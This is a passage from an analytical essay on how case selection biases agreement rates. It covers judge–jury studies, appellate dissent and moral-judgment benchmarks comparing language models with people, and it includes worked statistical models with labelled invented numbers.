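Earlier reviews cast doubt on whether Kalven and Zeisel ever published such a breakdown for civil cases. In *Jury Research in America*, Erlanger puts civil agreement at 78%, with neither judges nor juries consistently favouring one side. But he describes the finding about difficulty as one from criminal trials and says the corresponding civil data were not yet available. Saks wrote in 1981 that nobody had analysed and published those data. The later account may have applied the criminal finding to civil cases.

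Even if the civil finding is real, it concerns how difficult a case was, not how close. Kalven and Zeisel used "difficult" for cases that were hard to understand, and such a case can still have an obvious outcome, such as a complicated fraud with a signed confession. In the criminal trials, agreement barely depended on difficulty once closeness was held fixed. Judges and juries agreed less often in difficult trials (72%) than in easy ones (78%) because more of the difficult trials were close (66%, against 40% of the easy ones). A researcher who sorted the trials only by difficulty would find this small gap and miss the much larger one between clear and close cases.

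Eisenberg and colleagues also found that complexity had little effect on agreement. Judges and juries agreed in 76% of the trials that judges considered simple and 81% of those they considered moderately complex. The rate fell to 54% for highly complex evidence, but there were only 13 such trials.

### What guilty pleas and settlements remove

All of these rates describe trials. Eisenberg and colleagues' questionnaires covered a case only if the jury began to deliberate, so the data leave out defendants who pleaded guilty and charges that prosecutors or judges dropped. An even smaller share of civil cases reaches a jury. In 1992, juries decided only about 2% of the tort, contract and property cases that courts in the largest American counties closed.

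Guilty pleas probably remove many clear cases, because a defendant facing overwhelming evidence has little to gain from a trial. Dropped charges remove some of the weakest prosecutions. Suppose 900 of 1,000 defendants plead guilty and 100 go to trial, and a judge and a jury would agree in 95% of the plea cases and 75% of the trials. Agreement across all 1,000 cases would be 93%, but a study of trials would report 75%.

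The 95% is a guess, and no study of trials can check it. Some defendants plead guilty despite doubtful evidence because the prosecutor offers a much lighter sentence than they risk at trial. The more such pleas there are, the more close cases are missing from the data, and the nearer agreement on the missing cases might be to 75%. Settlements in civil suits raise the same problem. The Priest–Klein model predicts that settlements remove mostly clear cases, but models with private information do not predict this.

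Plea bargaining also makes it hard to compare courts. Judges and juries agreed in 89% of trials in Maricopa County and 88% in Los Angeles, but only 66% in the Bronx and 64% in Washington. Eisenberg and colleagues warn against concluding that judges and juries in the Bronx would judge the same case more differently than those elsewhere. If Bronx juries have a reputation for acquitting, prosecutors and defence lawyers will take that into account when they bargain, and a different mix of cases will reach trial.

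### Whether estimates of jury accuracy extend to other cases

Agreement doesn't show who was right, but Spencer found a way to estimate how often juries reach the correct verdict without knowing what it was in any particular trial. In the simplest version, the judge and the jury are each correct with probability $p$, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the agreement rate is

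$$A = p^2 + (1-p)^2 .$$

An agreement rate of 77% gives $p$ = 87% for the trials from 2000 and 2001, and a rate of 80% gives 89% for Kalven and Zeisel's trials. The equation also has a lower solution, 13% for the newer trials, because two deciders who are nearly always wrong also agree, but Spencer uses the higher one.

Even the higher figures probably overstate jury accuracy. Judges and juries hear the same evidence, so misleading testimony can fool both, and the formula then counts their shared mistake as a sign of accuracy. Spencer shows that the method overstates jury accuracy if judges are on average at least as accurate as juries and their errors are independent or tend to coincide.

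The estimates apply only to the trials in the data. Spencer says this about the newer study, whose four courts were a convenience sample and contributed cases at unequal rates. The 87% figure therefore doesn't describe even the full caseload of those four courts, let alone cases that ended in guilty pleas.

The mix of cases affects accuracy as well as agreement. If we apply Spencer's formula separately to the clear and close trials among Kalven and Zeisel's 1,191, we estimate that juries were correct in about 95% of the clear trials and 72% of the close ones. These estimates depend on all the formula's assumptions, but they show how far a single average could mislead someone who applied it to cases that settled or ended in a plea.

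### How many appeals are easy

Appeals courts also have an agreement rate, because several judges usually vote on each case and any of them can dissent. Judges often say that only about 10% of cases are hard, in the sense that existing law does not settle them, while the Priest–Klein model predicts that most are. A low dissent rate could be taken as evidence for the judges' estimate.

The legal scholar Joshua Fischman argues that dissent rates don't measure the share of easy cases. Judges may decide a hard case unanimously because they share an outlook, or because one who disagrees would rather keep quiet than write a dissent. And a dissent in an easy case may be a mistake.

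Fischman starts from the premise that reasonable judges should not disagree in easy cases. If two judges do disagree, then either the case was hard or at least one of them made a clear error. A simplified version with two judges shows what follows. Let $d$ be the share of cases on which they disagree, $h$ the share of cases that are hard, and $e$ the share of cases in which each judge makes a clear error. Then

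$$d \le h + 2e .$$

Suppose the two judges disagree about 30% of cases. If they never make clear errors, at least 30% of the cases must be hard. If each makes a clear error in 5% of cases, at least 20% must be hard. If each errs in 15%, errors alone could explain all the disagreement, and there might be no hard cases. The disagreement rate rules out some combinations, such as 10% hard cases with a 5% error rate, but it doesn't show which of the others is true. It also sets no upper limit on the share of hard cases, since judges can agree about those too.

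Fischman applied the approach to two federal appeals courts. In asylum appeals in the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western United States, disagreement was so widespread that hard cases, clear errors or both must be common.

*Judicial Errors* estimates that decision-makers in Canadian refugee appeals disagree about at least 17% of cases, two and a half times what existing methods suggest, even though they approve only 14% on average. Approval rates alone can hide this disagreement, because two judges who each approve 14% of appeals would disagree about 28% of them if they approved entirely different people.

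Fischman studied votes in labor and environmental cases in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, and found them consistent with the judges' own account that 90% of cases are easy and 1% of decisions are clear errors. Under the two-judge formula, judges could then disagree in up to 12% of cases. The same votes would also fit a court with many more hard cases on which like-minded judges agreed.

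## Calculating how selection near the boundary changes agreement

The idea that judges and juries disagree about the cases between their boundaries also gives a simple model of human–AI agreement. We can use it to calculate how the agreement rate changes when an evaluator picks cases near the boundary. The numbers are invented, so the calculation shows only what effect selection can have. Whether the model's assumptions hold for real people, judges and AI systems is an empirical question, and there is some evidence on it.

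### Two boundaries on one line

We can place every moral case at a position $x$ on a line from clearly acceptable to clearly wrong, much as Priest and Klein did for lawsuits. We assume that the positions follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that people condemn every case above 0. A slightly lenient AI condemns only the cases above 0.3, so it disagrees with people about the cases between 0 and 0.3. These make up 11.8% of all cases, so the agreement rate is 88.2%.

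Suppose an evaluator keeps only the cases within 0.5 of the human boundary. That leaves 38.3% of the cases, including every case on which the AI and people disagree. The disagreement rate rises to 11.8/38.3, or 30.8%, and agreement falls to 69.2%. If the evaluator keeps only the cases within 0.3, the AI accepts all of them while people condemn half, so agreement is 50%.

In general, let $t$ be the distance between the two boundaries and let $w$ be the greatest distance from the human boundary that the evaluator allows. Agreement is then

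$$A(w) = 1 - \frac{\Phi(\min(t, w)) - \tfrac{1}{2}}{2\Phi(w) - 1},$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of the bell curve below $z$. The numerator is the share of all cases that cause a disagreement and survive the selection, and the denominator is the share of all cases that survive it.

We can add a very lenient AI, which condemns only the cases above 0.6.

| Cases in the test set | Share of all cases | Slightly lenient AI | Very lenient AI | Gap in points |
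|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 88.2% | 77.4% | 10.8 |
| Within 0.5 of the human boundary | 38.3% | 69.2% | 50.0% | 19.2 |
| Within 0.3 of the human boundary | 23.6% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0 |
| More than 0.5 from the human boundary | 61.7% | 100% | 94.4% | 5.6 |

Keeping only the cases within 0.5 of the human boundary nearly doubles the gap between the two AIs, because it removes many cases on which both agree with people. Keeping only those within 0.3 eliminates the gap, because the two AIs give different verdicts only on cases between 0.3 and 0.6. To tell two systems apart, an evaluator needs cases that lie between those systems' boundaries, and closeness to the human boundary is only a rough guide to finding them.

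### What a score near the boundary reveals

As the test set narrows around the human boundary, agreement approaches 50% for any AI whose boundary differs, for the same reason that plaintiffs' win rate does in the fifty-percent limit. People condemn about half of the cases in a narrow strip around their boundary, while the AI gives every case in the strip the same verdict, so the two agree on about half.

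This result holds for any bounded distribution of cases that is continuous and above zero at the boundary, not just the bell curve. In their proof for lawsuits, Lee and Klerman in effect magnify the area around the boundary as the strip of tried cases shrinks. The selection rule keeps its shape under the magnification, but the distribution of cases looks increasingly flat, so in the limit only the shape of the selection rule affects the result.

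The 50% result does require symmetric selection. In the same litigation model, plaintiffs who have sufficiently more at stake than defendants win every trial in the limit, because cases they are certain to win still go to trial. Agreement on lopsided moral test sets can also be far from 50%. The slightly lenient AI agrees with humans on 75% of the cases between −0.3 and 0.1 but only 25% of those between −0.1 and 0.3, although both ranges have the same width and include the human boundary. An evaluator who searches for "questionable behaviour" could easily collect more cases from one side of the boundary than the other without noticing.

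The test set within 0.3 also shows when the no-inferences hypothesis would be right. Every AI with a boundary at 0.3 or above scores 50% on it, so an evaluator can't use the score to tell a boundary at 0.3 from one at 3. Scores on the test set within 0.5 are more informative. An evaluator who knows how that set was made can calculate from a score of 69.2% that the AI's boundary is at 0.3. One who mistakes it for a random sample would put the boundary at 0.87, almost three times its true distance from the human one.

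Klerman and Lee reject the no-inferences hypothesis for trials because partial selection reduces changes in the plaintiff's win rate without eliminating them. In moral test sets, by contrast, moderate selection can increase a difference between two AIs as well as reduce it. Gelbach (2016) considers Klerman and Lee "unduly optimistic" about using win rates to measure legal change, because selection complicates the data. Evaluators are in a better position than legal scholars because they can choose and record the selection rule, while litigants usually negotiate in private.

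### Random error around a shared boundary

So far, the people and the AI have seen exactly where each case lies. Suppose instead that a person and an AI share the boundary at 0, but each sees a case's true position plus an error. The errors are independent and follow a bell curve with standard deviation $s$. For a case at distance $d$ from the boundary, each reaches the verdict that fits its true position with probability $p = \Phi(d/s)$. Their agreement rate is $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, as in Spencer's formula for judges and juries.

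At the boundary, $p$ and agreement are both 50%. At distance $s$, $p$ is 84% and agreement is about 73%. At distance $2s$, $p$ is 98% and agreement is about 96%. If $s$ is 0.5 and the cases follow the same bell curve as before, agreement is about 80% over all cases and 59% for cases within 0.5 of the boundary.

These figures compare the AI with one person. Independent errors mostly cancel out in the majority label of a large group, so the AI's agreement with that label is $p$. It is still 50% at the boundary but rises to 84% at distance $s$ and 98% at $2s$.

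The errors may not be independent. An AI learns from human writing, so a sympathetic narrator might mislead both the AI and its human judges. Let $r$ be the correlation between the two errors. Exactly at the boundary, each verdict depends only on whether the error is positive or negative, and the verdicts match when the errors have the same sign. The agreement rate is then

$$A(0) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi} .$$

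This follows from treating the errors as two arrows separated by an angle whose cosine is their correlation, $r$. The errors have opposite signs when a randomly placed line through the arrows' shared starting point separates them. If $r$ is 0.5, the angle is 60 degrees, so the line separates the arrows with probability 60/180, and agreement is 67%. If $r$ is 0.8, agreement is 80%.

As with judges and juries, high agreement on contested cases may therefore reflect only shared misreadings. Agreement between humans is also ambiguous. In *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), three annotators each chose between two actions in 100 everyday dilemmas, and pairs of them agreed about 65% to 69% of the time. A rate of 67% could come from independent errors if every dilemma lay about $0.8s$ from the boundary, or from errors with a correlation of 0.5 if every dilemma lay exactly on it.

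### Asking the same people again

We can test whether random error explains disagreement. If people disagree only because of passing errors, each person should also change their own answer when the same case comes up again.

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people to choose which of two patients should receive a kidney. The patients differed in features such as the years of life they would gain and how long they had waited. In the larger of two experiments, six pairs of patients came up twice in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. The researchers analysed the answers of the 52 participants who answered at least half of the questions.

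On three pairs with an obvious choice, people gave their own most frequent answer at least 99% of the time. On three contested pairs, they did so 86% to 88% of the time. Answers to one of the contested pairs split 53% to 47%. If everyone had shared a boundary and differed only through random error, each person would have chosen almost at random on this pair, and their more frequent answer would have made up only about 60% of their choices. The observed figure was 86%, so most of the disagreement on this pair came from lasting differences between people.

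Some random error remained, and it seems to occur near each person's own boundary rather than a common one. The researchers used each participant's choices to estimate how much weight they gave each feature, then calculated a score for every patient. On the contested pairs, people were less consistent when their own scores for the two patients were close. They also took longer when they departed from their usual choice.

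A further analysis suggests that people may be less stable than their answers to the six repeated pairs indicate. The researchers fitted a statistical model to each participant's answers in each session, then used the models to predict choices for all possible pairs of patients. Two models of the same person gave the same prediction for an average of 80% of pairs, not much more than the 73% for models of different people. Imperfect fitting explains part of the disagreement between models of the same person, since models of an artificial respondent who always followed one rule matched on only 89% of pairs.

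An evaluator can run the same test on an AI by repeating each case. If the AI's boundary differs from people's, the disagreements recur and go in one direction. For example, the AI keeps accepting what people condemn. If the boundary is shared but the AI makes random errors around it, the disagreements go in both directions and change from one run to the next. Either could explain a drop in agreement on contested cases, including Russo and colleagues' finding that models match people less closely as consensus falls.

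### How two models can change places

The very lenient AI cannot outscore the slightly lenient one, whatever cases the evaluator selects. It disagrees with people about every case between 0 and 0.6, which includes every case where the slightly lenient AI disagrees with them. A ranking can reverse only if each model does better than the other on some cases.

The ranking of two models reversed in the earlier table. The first agreed with humans on 97% of clear cases and 60% of contested ones, and the second on 93% and 75%. The first was 4 points better on clear cases and the second was 15 points better on contested ones, so the second took the lead once the contested share passed 4/(4 + 15), or about 21%. A company that screens routine complaints might reasonably choose the first model, and one that handles only disputed appeals might choose the second.

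Models could differ in this way if one had a misplaced boundary and the other was careless. Compare the slightly lenient AI with a careless AI that has the same boundary as people but gives the opposite verdict in a random 15% of cases, however clear they are. Over all cases, the slightly lenient AI agrees with people more often, by 88.2% to 85%. Within 0.5 of the boundary, the careless AI agrees more often, by 85% to 69.2%. Testing only close cases greatly lowers measured agreement for an AI with a misplaced boundary but doesn't change it for a careless one.

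### When the bias vanishes or changes sign

A single formula covers all these examples. Let $\pi$ be the chance that a case enters the test set, with average $\bar{\pi}$ over the target population. Let $m$ be 1 if the AI's verdict on the case matches the human one and 0 if it does not. The bias is then

$$A_{\text{test}} - A_{\text{target}} = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(\pi, m)}{\bar{\pi}} .$$

The covariance is negative when agreement is lower on the cases most likely to enter the test set. When the evaluator keeps only cases within 0.5 of the boundary, the covariance for the slightly lenient AI is −0.073. Dividing by 0.383 gives −0.19, the fall in agreement from 88.2% to 69.2%.

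The bias is zero whenever selection and agreement are uncorrelated. Random sampling makes them uncorrelated for every AI. Selecting contested cases also causes no bias if the AI agrees with people equally often on every kind of case, as the careless AI does. Two distortions can also cancel out, for example if a test set contains too many contested cases and too many extremely clear ones.

The bias becomes positive if an AI errs more often on clear cases than on contested ones. Suppose an AI is so reluctant to criticise anyone that it agrees with people on only 80% of clear cases but on 90% of contested ones. It would score 81% on a population with 10% contested cases and 88% on a test set with 80% contested cases. The relationship advice in *Recognition Without Authorization* followed a similar pattern.

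Selecting cases near the boundary can also raise an agreement score that starts below 50%. If people condemn 80% of all cases and an AI condemns none, they agree on 20% of cases overall but on about half of those near the human boundary. In both examples, an evaluator who assumed that hard cases always lower the score would correct it in the wrong direction.

### When several values conflict

All of this assumes that we can place every case on a single line. If so, and if nobody made random errors, a stricter judge would condemn everything a more lenient one did, plus some other cases. Sigstad tested this in *Monotonicity among Judges*, using three courts where several judges vote on the same case.

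The strict-to-lenient ordering failed in 35% of disputed cases in the São Paulo Appeal Court, 49% in the Brazilian Superior Court and 42% in the United States Supreme Court. Two of the São Paulo judges, Coelho and Castro, decided 59 cases together and voted the same way in 83% of them. Coelho was stricter in 14% and Castro in 3%. If both had judged the cases on a single line without error, the same judge would have been stricter every time they disagreed. *Judicial Errors* estimates that two judges who approve the same share of Canadian refugee claims disagree on 13% of claimants. On a single line without error, they would have the same boundary and never disagree.

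Either random error or different values could explain some of these results. BI Norwegian Business School's *Are strict judges always strict?* (2026) gives the example of a judge who is tough on drug offences but lenient towards white-collar crime. But Sigstad found that judges who were strict about one type of crime tended to be strict about others, and that the judges who voted for the harsher outcome were on average the stricter ones in all but 4% to 11% of disputed cases. So the single line describes judges' general leanings fairly well but often fails in individual cases, and an evaluator who selects unusual cases relies on individual cases.

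Suppose each act has one score for honesty and another for how much good it does. The scores are independent and follow the same bell curve centered on zero. People condemn an act if the sum of its scores is negative, while an AI condemns it if the honesty score alone is negative. The two scores have the same sign in half of all cases, and the AI always agrees with people on those. In the other half, the scores conflict, and the one further from zero determines the human verdict. That is the honesty score half the time, so the AI agrees with people on half of the conflicts and 75% of all cases.

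Suppose an AI condemns every lie, while people accept lies that do enough good to outweigh the dishonesty. An evaluator who collects only lies that people accept will find 0% agreement, and one who collects only lies that do too little good to justify them will find 100%, though both test sets consist entirely of moral trade-offs. Not all the disagreements are close calls, since nearly everyone would accept a small lie that saves a life and the AI would still condemn it.

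Real models also appear to weigh values differently from people. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) gave language models from 2024 and 2025 some of the kidney choices designed by Boerstler and colleagues. When one patient was better on every feature, the models chose that patient, as did more than 90% of people. In several scenarios where the features conflicted, most models chose the patient that the human majority rejected. Their agreement with the majority label in those scenarios was below 50%, which independent errors around a shared boundary can't produce on average.

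In a separate experiment with eight patient profiles, people generally put age before drinking habits but made exceptions. Two DeepSeek models chose the younger patient every time, while Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 always chose the lighter drinker. Dickerson and colleagues conclude that these differences are stable features of how the models resolve conflicts rather than noise. Their scenarios cover only a few trade-offs in one area of medicine, so a different selection could give a much higher or lower agreement rate.

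The annotators for *Moral Safety in LLMs* also seem to have differed more about values than about facts. They almost always agreed on whether an action would benefit the person described, with a score of 0.92 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Their agreement on which action to choose was only 0.32 to 0.36.

Selecting cases can change the agreement rate and also hide how people weigh different considerations. *Case Selection and the Study of Judicial Politics* (Kastellec and Lax, 2008) simulated a Supreme Court that decided police searches by giving fixed weights to facts such as whether the search took place in a home. In each simulation, the Court heard up to 300 cases, about 120 chosen by a selection rule and the rest at random. Kastellec and Lax then tried to recover the weights from the Court's decisions.

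Using every available case, the researchers detected the influence of each fact in nearly all simulations. With 300 random cases, they often missed the weaker facts, and most selection rules made detection less reliable still. Close cases, where either outcome was about equally likely, were less misleading than anomalous ones, where the outcome went against the one the facts strongly favored. In many simulations with anomalous cases, the researchers would have dismissed facts that mattered to the Court.

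Kastellec and Lax use this result to explain a puzzle in an earlier study of how often lower courts follow the Supreme Court. The study estimated the Court's weights from the cases it chose to hear, predicted how it would decide other cases, and found that appeals courts departed from those predictions 21% of the time. But in 42% of these apparent departures, the judges also went against their own political leanings, as when a liberal panel seemed to defy the Court to uphold a search, and it is hard to see why they would do that. Kastellec and Lax think the main reason is that the selected cases distorted the estimated weights, so some of the departures were not real. An evaluator who estimates human values from contested dilemmas, then uses those estimates to predict human verdicts on ordinary cases, could find false disagreements with an AI in the same way.

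## Checking test sets built from disputed or clear cases

To calculate the bias in an agreement rate, an evaluator needs to know whether the cases most likely to enter the test set are also those where the AI agrees with people least. Papers rarely report this, but most describe how the researchers collected, filtered and labelled their cases. From that description, an evaluator can often work out the selection rule and sometimes the direction of the bias.

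### Forum posts at every level of consensus

Russo and colleagues started with all 22,451 posts on r/AmItheAsshole from July to December 2024, along with 684,360 direct replies. They kept only the replies that either cleared or blamed the person who posted. Replies that blamed everyone, blamed nobody or asked for more information made up 1.4% of the verdicts, so dropping them changed little.

The filter for memorised posts removed far more. The researchers asked a language model, GPT-4o-mini, three times whether each rewritten post came from the forum, and removed the post if any answer was yes. Only 1,618 dilemmas, or 7.2%, remained.

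The filter could also have changed the mix of clear and contested cases. A story about outrageous behaviour may be easier to recognise as typical of the forum than one about a mild quarrel between flatmates. The remaining dilemmas average 32 judgments each, close to the 30.5 replies per post in the full collection, so the filter doesn't seem to have favoured popular posts. The researchers could easily check whether it favoured contested ones, because they have the votes on all 22,451 posts.

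The paper describes five consensus bands of fixed width, from 0.5–0.6 up to 0.9–1.0, and reports 324, 324, 324, 323 and 323 dilemmas in them. Fixed-width bands almost never hold equal numbers, but dividing 1,618 dilemmas into fifths gives exactly these sizes. The researchers could have discarded dilemmas to balance the bands, but the filter alone accounts for the fall to 1,618. More likely, they ranked the dilemmas by consensus and cut the list into five equal parts, which would make the band labels only approximate. Either way, the equal sizes aren't evidence that a fifth of the forum's disputes split people almost evenly.

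Across all the dilemmas, the share of "acceptable" verdicts from three OpenAI models differed from the human share by 0.23 to 0.25 on average. The difference was 0.29 to 0.34 for models from other companies and 0.22 for a panel that pooled several models' answers. For both the single models and the panel, the difference grew as human consensus fell, and the panel's reached about 0.31 where people were most divided.

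Russo and colleagues tested whether the models were answering for the wrong kind of person. They told a model to answer as a forum member of a certain age and gender, or gave it a profile inferred from a commenter's activity elsewhere on Reddit. The gaps were 0.29 and 0.27, no smaller than those of the OpenAI models without a persona. The reasons people and models gave suggest that the models' narrower range of values may explain the gaps instead. The ten values that models mentioned most often made up 81.6% of their mentions, compared with 35.2% for people's top ten, and the difference in variety was greatest for the most contested dilemmas.

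The researchers then gave the models different sets of values to reason from, drawn from those people mention when discussing similar topics. This reduced the average gap from 22 percentage points to 8, and the gap on the most contested dilemmas from 31 to 5. The values came from the same collection of comments that the models were compared with, so the improvement might be smaller on new dilemmas. Still, a change in prompting can reverse the effect of selection. A test set full of contested dilemmas would make the models look less like people than they do on average if they weren't given the values, but slightly more like people if they were.

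### Patients who differ in one way or several

In the kidney-allocation study by Dickerson and colleagues, the rule for selecting cases is part of the experimental design. One experiment used 14 choices between two patients, who could differ in age, drinking habits and number of dependents. The patients differed in only one of these features in nine of the choices, and in two or more in the other five. Earlier researchers had given people the same 14 choices. Each model answered the full set 60 times.

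When the patients differed only in age or drinking, the models generally agreed with the human majority and chose the younger patient or the lighter drinker. As in the study's other kidney choices, they agreed less often when several features conflicted. The researchers conclude that models mostly match people in unambiguous cases and diverge where people themselves disagree. The mix of nine simple choices and five trade-offs helped the researchers isolate each feature, but it does not show how often real allocation decisions involve trade-offs, so it is unclear what population of decisions an average over the 14 choices would represent.

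A model can also disagree with most people on a choice that looks simple. When the patients differed only in their number of dependents, Claude 3.5 Haiku preferred the patient with fewer, unlike the majority of humans. An evaluator who sorted the choices by how many features differed, without looking at the votes, would have counted this choice as a clear case.

In the study, people chose the less popular patient in 17.31% of their responses, which means that the average consensus level was about 0.83. The corresponding figures for the models ranged from 0.24% to 6.19%. These must show how often each model departed from its own usual choice, rather than how often it disagreed with people. A model that goes against the human majority every time on just one of 14 choices already disagrees with it in 7.1% of its responses, which is more than the highest figure, 6.19% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Llama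 3.3, at 0.24%, was extremely consistent, but a model can be just as consistent when it disagrees with people.

### OpenAI's survey and the 80% figure

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compared public opinion with the company's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each read 5 to 20 requests to a chatbot and ranked four possible answers to each. OpenAI reported that people agreed with the Model Spec about 80% of the time.

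The 80% measures how well people's preferences match one model's interpretation of the Model Spec, not how often people agree with ChatGPT in ordinary conversations. OpenAI had GPT-5 Thinking read the document and rank the same four answers, then compared its ranking with people's. A chatbot could interpret the document perfectly and still fail to follow it. OpenAI also acknowledges that GPT-5 Thinking's earlier training on human preferences probably affected its interpretation, which could make the document look more popular than it is.

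OpenAI also selected requests for which the ideal behaviour might be subjective, whereas many real users want help with a spreadsheet or a recipe. This choice by itself probably lowered agreement. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories, so a survey with more such requests would probably have found less agreement.

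The answers, on the other hand, may have raised the figure. OpenAI generated them to represent different realistic opinions, and it is easier to agree on a ranking when the answers are far apart. A user who asks ChatGPT the same question twice usually gets two similar replies, and people might agree much less about which of those is better. The meaning of 80% also depends on the number of options. Guessing would produce 50% agreement if people chose between two answers, but 25% if they picked a favourite out of four.

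Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) released more data from this project in *CoVal*, which provides some evidence about how the choice of answers affects measured agreement. Participants had written and rated criteria for a good answer, such as "warn the user about the legal risks". After cleaning, the dataset contained 986 contested requests and about 15,000 criteria. The researchers scored answers by how well they met the criteria, then asked 982 people to rank new answers to 140 of the requests. People preferred the higher-scoring answer a little over 60% of the time. The scores predicted people's preferences only slightly better than chance when two answers had similar scores, and predicted them better as the gap widened. An evaluator can therefore raise or lower measured agreement by choosing answers whose scores are further apart or closer together, without changing the requests.

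Hitzig and colleagues say their data can't support strong claims about how people in general would respond, because the results depend on who took part and which scenarios they saw. The source of the answers also matters. In the new round, the researchers had a model rewrite the most popular earlier answer, once to meet more of the criteria and once to be more helpful in general. People's rankings of these answers therefore don't measure how useful the scores are on a random pair of chatbot replies.

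Who writes the options can affect models and people differently. Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, added two less obvious courses of action to each of 307 two-option dilemmas. People wrote the additions for 164 dilemmas, and GPT-5 wrote them for the other 143. Human participants chose one of the additions 60.4% of the time when people had written them and 62.2% when GPT-5 had. For fifteen language models, the figures were 41.0% and 82.0%. The two groups contain different dilemmas, which could explain some of the difference. But if authorship is responsible, an evaluator who has a model write the options could change human–AI agreement without changing the moral questions.

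### Test sets of clear cases

The ETHICS collection, which Machidon and colleagues later drew on, had the opposite selection rule. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues built it for *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020) to test whether language models could predict widely shared moral judgments, so they excluded ambiguous dilemmas. Paid workers in the United States, Canada and Great Britain wrote most of the scenarios, and the researchers took longer ones from Reddit. For the short everyday scenarios, each worker described one act that was clearly wrong and another that was not. The researchers avoided divisive topics such as mercy killing and capital punishment. Other workers then relabelled the scenarios, and the researchers threw out any with low agreement.

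More than 130,000 examples remained. Using clear cases was reasonable in 2020, when the models the researchers tested often failed on obvious ones. But ETHICS is a poor test of how models judge contested cases, because a high score on clear cases can hide a misplaced boundary, as it did for the slightly lenient AI in the earlier example.

When Machidon and colleagues chose 500 cases from ETHICS, they also dropped cases that seemed too shallow. This probably restored some of the difficulty that their first selection rule had removed. The three leading models' agreement rates, 88.3% to 88.9%, were about the same as the rate at which the human judges agreed with one another, 88.1%.

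These figures look as though the models had reached human level, but they measure different things. The models' figures compare a model with a majority label, while the human figure compares pairs of individual judges. When three people choose between two verdicts, all three pairs agree if the case is unanimous, and one pair in three agrees if it isn't. If $u$ is the share of unanimous cases, pairwise agreement is

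$$u + \frac{1-u}{3} .$$

Setting this equal to 0.881 gives $u$ = 0.82, so the judges were unanimous on about 82% of the cases and split two to one on about 18%. Only one of the three judges was in the minority on each split case, so on average the judges matched the majority label about 94% of the time. That figure is slightly inflated because each judge's own vote helped decide the label, but it is clearly higher than the models' 88% to 89%.

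A moral case that is clear to one group can still divide another. Hendrycks and colleagues had selected for agreement among their own workers, but a small panel of Central Europeans still split on 18% of the cases. Cultural differences could explain some of these splits, as could the second round of selection, which may have favoured more arguable cases.

We can't tell from the overall rates how the models did on the split cases. Claude disagreed with the majority label on 11.1% of all cases. If it missed half of the split cases, it must have matched about 97% of the unanimous ones. If it matched every split case, it must have matched only about 86% of the unanimous ones. These two possibilities would call for different corrections, and the researchers could show which is closer to the truth by publishing the agreement rate for each group.

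### Clear and ambiguous cases in one test set

A test set can include both clear and disputed cases and keep them separate. MoralChoice, the dataset introduced in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (2023), has 687 low-ambiguity and 680 high-ambiguity scenarios, each with a choice between two actions. In one low-ambiguity scenario, a driver can slow down for a pedestrian or speed up and hit them. In one high-ambiguity scenario, a terminally ill mother asks for help to end her life. An evaluator can report results for each group separately, then weight them to suit the target population. Having nearly equal numbers makes the groups easier to compare, but it does not mean that half of all moral choices are ambiguous.

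The two groups aren't quite divided by how much people agree, though. Human annotators recorded which of ten common moral rules, such as "do not kill", each action would break. In the ambiguous scenarios both actions break a rule, while in the clear ones one option is obviously better. People could still be nearly unanimous about an ambiguous scenario, for example when one action is a white lie and the other would get someone killed. To calculate an agreement rate for the ambiguous group, an evaluator would first have to collect human verdicts, which would also show how much people agree on each scenario.

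Keeping the groups separate lets researchers test the common assumption that models are reliable on clear cases. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) put a short story with no bearing on the moral choice before each MoralChoice scenario. The stories were pleasant (such as a picnic), neutral (getting ready for work) or unpleasant (a foul smell). In the ambiguous scenarios, the stories shifted the probability that a model would choose a given action by 10 to 21 percentage points on average.

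The clear scenarios were affected too. Adding unpleasant stories lowered a small Llama model's probability of choosing the better action by an average of 29.69 points. Most of that drop seems to have come from adding any story at all, because unpleasant stories never lowered a model's average by more than about 9 points compared with neutral ones. Telling the models to ignore irrelevant context didn't reliably help.

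Three of the four models were small, and the effects were consistently weaker for the fourth, GPT-4.1, so today's leading models may be less affected. A change in probability also doesn't always change the verdict. A model whose probability of braking for the pedestrian falls from 95% to 65% will still usually brake. But real users surround their questions with irrelevant details, and most test scenarios are short and leave such details out. If 90% of the target population consists of clear cases, a 10-point drop in agreement on those cases lowers the overall rate by 9 points, while the same drop on the contested 10% lowers it by only 1. Shaw and colleagues therefore give evaluators a good reason to measure agreement on clear cases under realistic conditions instead of assuming that it is close to 100%.

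### Cases chosen because a model got them wrong

The selection rules so far have depended on people's disagreement or on what researchers consider disputed. Some builders instead test candidate cases on a model and keep the ones it fails. This makes a test set challenging, but it unfairly lowers the score of the model used for filtering, and it lowers other models' scores to the extent that they make the same mistakes.

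Suppose three models each agree with people on 900 of 1,000 cases, and an evaluator keeps only the 100 cases the first model missed. The first model now scores 0%. If the second comes from the same company and missed 70 of the same cases, it scores 30%. If the third missed only 10 of them, it scores 90%, even though all three models agree with people equally often on the full set.

The first model's score also tends to rise when someone repeats the test. If half of its 100 misses were chance slips on cases where it agrees with people nine times out of ten, it will match about 45 of those 50 on a second run. Its score then goes from 0% to 45% even though the model has not improved.

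Something similar may have happened in the study by Madur, who picked out the 21 scenarios on which five models had disagreed in their quick-answer mode. When the models had time to reason, the average number of agreeing pairs on these scenarios rose from 5.4 to 6.7 out of 10. Over all 100 scenarios, however, agreement hardly changed, going from 0.78 to 0.79 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. New disagreements on the other 79 scenarios, where agreement had started out perfect and could only fall, must have cancelled most of the gain. The rise on the 21 scenarios could mean that reasoning brings models together on hard cases, but a group selected for disagreement will almost always show more agreement the second time.

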